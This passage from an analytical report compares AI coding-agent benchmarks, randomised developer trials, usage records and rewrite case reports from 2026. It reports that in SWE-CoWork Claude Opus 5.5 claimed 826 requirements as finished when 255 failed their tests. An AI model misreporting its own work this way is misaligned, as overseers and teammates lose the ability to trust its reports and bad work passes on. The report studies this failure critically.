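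Some of that gap may be a difference in units. If the companies measured tasks by the time an employee familiar with the code would need, the contractor effect alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33 to roughly 2 to 7. Naam's estimates for METR's side are also inferred from another index. Unclear goals and stricter standards could easily explain the rest. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, as its maintainer study also found. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate a day of a professional's job.

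### Success half the time

An agent that fails half the time is of little use for work that nobody checks. METR replies that the 80% horizon has followed a similar trend to the 50% horizon, although Kwa and colleagues found it was about five times shorter. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

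The similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are weaker evidence than they seem. In comparisons of curves by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian, using one slope for all models predicted new results better than giving each model its own, so the data apparently contain little separate information about reliability. With a shared slope, the formula makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate.

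For the example agent with a four-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. Even that may be too long, because the curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, which real agents sometimes fail. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for unattended work.

### Where length may stop measuring difficulty

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra had raised the guess to over 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is between the two guesses.

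Cotra also doubts that horizons of several weeks will mean much. Five people couldn't split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a team can divide a month-long project into parts, and Cotra suspects that many such projects are collections of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

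One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. A migration that would take one person a year but a large team three weeks would then count as a three-week task.

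## Comparing benchmark scores with real software work

Even when the tasks are long, a time horizon is still a test result. An agent's value to a company also depends on things that METR's tasks leave out, such as colleagues, vague requests and the time users spend supervising it. Four kinds of evidence help in comparing test results with that value.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
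|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with workplace conditions | Whether an agent can finish a job that resembles company work | Whether real colleagues and projects are like the simulated ones |
| Randomised trials | Whether AI changes how long developers take | Whether the result holds for other developers, other tasks and newer tools |
| Records of use | What people ask agents to do, and how often the work seems to succeed | What would have happened without the agent |
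| Case reports | What a team has managed at least once | How often similar attempts fail |

### Ten tasks from private companies

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks set in private codebases that the firm licensed from companies. One company runs an events app with more than 200,000 users, and another has processed over 100,000 bank statements.

In one task, a billing service has been sending invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside service that calculates tax from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem and still issue the invoice. Once the customer has paid, the program has to file the sale with the tax service under the same invoice number. Each rule is simple, but the agent has to find where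 the existing code handles each one, and missing a single case can put the wrong tax on a customer's bill.

Specific Labs ran eight models, most in their makers' own harnesses, and gave each model eight attempts at every task, for 640 attempts in all. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last at 16.2%, though it had scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The harness, the languages and the kind of task all differed between the two tests, so the 80-point drop doesn't measure how much harder company work is.

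The score is also very uncertain because the benchmark has only ten tasks. If Fable 5.1's results vary between tasks and between attempts in the same proportions as in the earlier example with 66 tasks, the standard error for tasks of this kind is about 12 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 14% to 63%. The benchmark is decent evidence that leading agents often fail at this sort of work, but weak evidence about which is best. Outsiders also can't check the graders because the code is private.

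### A simulated software company

Real-SWE's instructions are brief but describe the job. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the agent has to find out what the job is. It has 101 development assignments in 101 real repositories, each set in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, describes the set-up in more detail. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words. It has to get the remaining requirements from colleagues (six on average), a project board, documents and old chats, which sometimes contradict each other. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the colleagues. The agent has eight hours to gather the requirements, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines on average, about five times as many as a typical DeepSWE solution.

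| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues fewer than one message on average and obtained less than 2% of the requirements they held.

The leaders could pass 63% of the tests but complete under 8% of the assignments because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. Here is an invented example with three assignments of ten tests each.

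| | With the short note | With all requirements given |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Assignment B | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Assignment C | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tests passed | 63% | 80% |
| Assignments completed | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The right-hand column is modeled on a result from Xuan and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, so missing information had evidently caused many of the failed tests, but neither model completed any more assignments.

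Some of the remaining failures were clearly the agent's fault. Opus 5.5 usually took its first question to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the team could trace to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent knew. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. These false reports may be the most harmful fault for a real team, because bad work can then pass to the next person.

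Faulty tests could explain some of the rest. If even one test demands a detail that the assignment doesn't state, as happened in many SWE-bench Pro tasks, an agent can do good work and still fail. TokenWave AI, the company behind SWE-CoWork, has published the code and data, so someone could audit the tests as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Pro. Real colleagues might also answer differently from GPT-5.6 Terra.

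The payments company Stripe found a similar gap when it tested agents on payment integrations. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents scored 78.1% on average, yet they met all the requirements in just 29.4% of runs.

### Adding fewer conditions at a time

SWE-CoWork adds colleagues, scattered requirements and very large changes at once, so its scores don't show how much each one matters. A more controlled experiment keeps the tasks the same and changes one thing. *SWE-Touch* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one by Tan and colleagues, who took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had a simulated user edit the code while the agent worked. The edits were plausible but conflicted with the agent's work.

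Across nine models, the resolution rate fell by an average of 7.7 points. In nearly two-thirds of the failures, the agent did not detect that the code had changed and kept working from the version it had read earlier. The drop is small compared with the gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-CoWork, so interruptions of this kind probably explain only a little of that gap.

Companies also often split their software across several repositories, and one change may require edits in more than one. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) collected 171 such changes and checked that editing only some of the repositories wasn't enough. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 58.48%. The most common failure, at 44.2%, was code in one repository that didn't match the code in another.

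Developers also often take over projects from other people. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests agents on 37 targets in projects with a history of requests, where later requests had changed some of the earlier ones. The agents' code mostly built and passed the old tests, but it met every requirement only about 5% to 8% of the time. When the agents updated the list of requirements, they sometimes dropped older ones that still applied.

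Colleagues and interruptions alone don't seem to be enough to make the best agents fail. Each of the 56 tests in *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates a nine-hour office day with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and new events arriving throughout. Most of the work isn't programming. Claude Fable 5.2 completed every duty without taking a prohibited action on 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models did so on fewer than 20%. Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than the leading models on SWE-CoWork, so the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Still, the result makes it more likely that SWE-CoWork is hard because it combines coordination with thousands of lines of code.

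### METR's trial of early 2025

None of these benchmarks includes a human developer, so they can't show whether AI saves anyone time. METR tested this between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks should be about equally difficult, so a difference in average completion time is evidence of AI's effect.

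Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster with it. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The Next Web attributes the slowdown to time spent correcting the AI's errors, steering it and waiting for it.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers were using tools from early 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of an hour or two. They also knew their projects well, with an average of five years' experience according to Fortune. Even with those tools, someone new to the code might have gained more. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because it didn't depend on how good the tools were. It is a reason to distrust any productivity figure based on people's own estimates of the time they saved.

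### Why the trial couldn't be repeated

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports the results and explains why it does not trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
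| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. But the original estimate and the one for the returning developers differ by 37 points. If the two estimates were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 15 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Something had changed for those developers, though part of the change may have been in which tasks they chose.

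Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and this caused two problems. Some declined to take part. Others took part but held back particular tasks, as between 30% and 50% of developers admitted doing. One developer said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total for all ten tasks from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial would show a saving of 10%, from 80 hours to 72. Random assignment can't correct this, because the two most affected tasks never enter the trial.

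The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't easily say how long one task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

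The Next Web reports that METR published a survey in May instead. A survey avoids the refusals, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong by about 40 points in 2025.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more promising design, in which all participants use AI and are randomly assigned a model. In the pilot, they had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI, and they couldn't hold back tasks, since METR supplied the work. However, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used a single task with a numerical score, the kind of work that suits agents best.

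### Four hundred thousand Claude Code sessions

Records of ordinary use also avoid the refusals, because nobody has to change how they work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. In every session, a person and the agent took turns.

Anthropic couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it used a language model to classify the outcome of each session from its transcript. A session counts as a verified success if the model classifies the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

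In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time. The first figure must leave out some successful sessions, because a developer who gets a good answer and closes the window without committing anything leaves no firm evidence. The second figure includes unfinished work. The true share of fully successful sessions is presumably between the two, but the study's data can't narrow that range much.

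People in other occupations did almost as well in such sessions, reaching verified success 29% of the time and partial success 88% of the time. Knowledge of the problem mattered more than occupation. Users whom the model rated as novices at their task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Some of that difference may come from the method, because the model judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to check, and a user who asks for tests also creates the evidence that verified success requires. Partial success was also higher, at 91–92% compared with 77% for novices, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

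The sessions are also very different from a benchmark run. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took roughly ten actions in each. On SWE-bench, the agent gets the issue text and no further input from a user. Repairing broken code, the main task in SWE-bench, fell from 33% of sessions to 19% in seven months.

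Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. The study also leaves out sessions in which Claude Code ran without a person taking part. Those sessions are a substantial share of its use and are the most similar to a benchmark.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured agents' success rate on work given to them by its own research staff. An AI system judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long a person would have needed and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

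OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main estimates, which count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but the mix of tasks changed over the same period. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs and 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and the success rates never changed. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from zero to 39%, overall success would rise from 25% to 46%, almost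 as much as the reported gain.

Real delegation is far more varied than that, and the models improved between March and October, so the change is unlikely to be due entirely to the mix of tasks. But researchers handed over much more monitoring in 2026, according to the September report. They also learn which jobs agents do well and delegate those. Giving the March and October agents the same set of tasks would show how much of the change came from better models and how much from researchers' choice of tasks.

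The unaided rate also leaves out much of the agents' useful work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The rate excludes such a task even if a researcher spent only five minutes correcting the agent and saved an afternoon.

Other company figures measure different things. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. That figure reflects what users asked for and doesn't measure the results they got. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The 26% and 46% figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

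Both companies are studying products they sell, and outsiders can't check the judgements against the transcripts. The companies have published some unflattering details, such as the interventions and the 25% success rate on serving code, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely. It would be harder to spot a classifier that labels work as successful too readily. In SWE-CoWork, almost a third of the requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as finished failed their tests, and a judge who relied on the agent's own account would have missed those failures.

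### Two large rewrites

The most impressive reports of agentic coding in 2026 describe engineers rewriting existing programs in another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the rewrite in 11 days.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a similar project at GitHub, which rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the directing, with support from a team. The engineer said the AI bill was about $120,000 and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

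Rewrites suit agents because the old program settles most arguments about what the new one should do. If *f* is the old program and *g* the new one, a tester can choose almost any input *x* and check that

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

When a task is to reproduce an existing program, nobody has to work out the correct answers in advance, because running the original provides them. A new feature has no original to run, so somebody has to decide what should happen in each case and write a test for it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) draws the same distinction between ProgramBench, where the agent can run the original program on any input, and NL2Repo, which supplies only a written specification, as is usual in real development.

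An existing test suite also helps if it checks the program from outside. For example, a Bun test written in JavaScript can run unchanged on both the original and the rewrite. In a rewrite, the agent can also read the original source, which ProgramBench withholds, and port it one part at a time. The old code already contains most of the planning decisions that Claude Code's users make themselves.

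The engineers can't have read everything closely. At 1,000 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, 535,000 lines would take 535 hours, and there are only 264 hours in 11 days. Supervision on that scale has to mostly mean directing the agents, deciding which tests to trust, looking into failures and reading selected parts. People still have to decide which old bugs to keep, since other software may depend on them, and when the new version is safe to release.

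Two versions of a program can produce the same output on every test and still differ in speed, memory use, security, ease of maintenance or behaviour when many things happen at once.

These reports prove that such projects can succeed, but they don't show how often, because a team whose rewrite failed is less likely to write about it. Both reports also come from interested parties, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. The figure of a year or two is an estimate by someone who had just done the work with AI, and the developers in METR's study misjudged much smaller time savings.

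### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

All the methods show that agents get most of a job right far more often than they finish it. The gap appears in SWE-CoWork and in Stripe's test, and METR's maintainers found it in patches that had already passed. It matters less when a person can complete the work, which may be why people use agents so heavily despite the low completion rates.

The evidence also consistently shows that people still supply much of what makes the work succeed. Claude Code's users made most of the planning decisions, and OpenAI's researchers often had to step in on longer tasks. In SWE-CoWork, the complete requirements raised the share of tests passed by 16 percentage points.

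The sources seem to conflict over how long a task agents can handle. On METR's newest suite, GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about a working week, yet in October agents at OpenAI completed slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. These task lengths differ by more than a factor of ten. Naam found a similar gap, and the same explanations apply here. OpenAI may be measuring task length by how long the work takes people who already know the code, and its tasks are less tidy than METR's.

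SWE-CoWork's completion rate is under 8%, compared with OpenAI's 46%, but SWE-CoWork's assignments are far larger, and researchers choose what to delegate. An employee who gave agents every ticket in the queue would probably see a rate between the two.

The widest disagreement is between METR's second trial, where new developers saved perhaps 4% of their time, and GitHub's engineer, who estimated that AI saved several person-years on a rewrite. Selection explains part of the gap, because developers held back from the trial the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and a rewrite is an extreme example. METR also compared times for jobs that developers were going to do anyway. If GitHub would never have spent a year or two of a team's time on the rewrite, AI didn't save that time, and the gain is the new version's value to GitHub, minus the $120,000 and the engineers' three and a half months.
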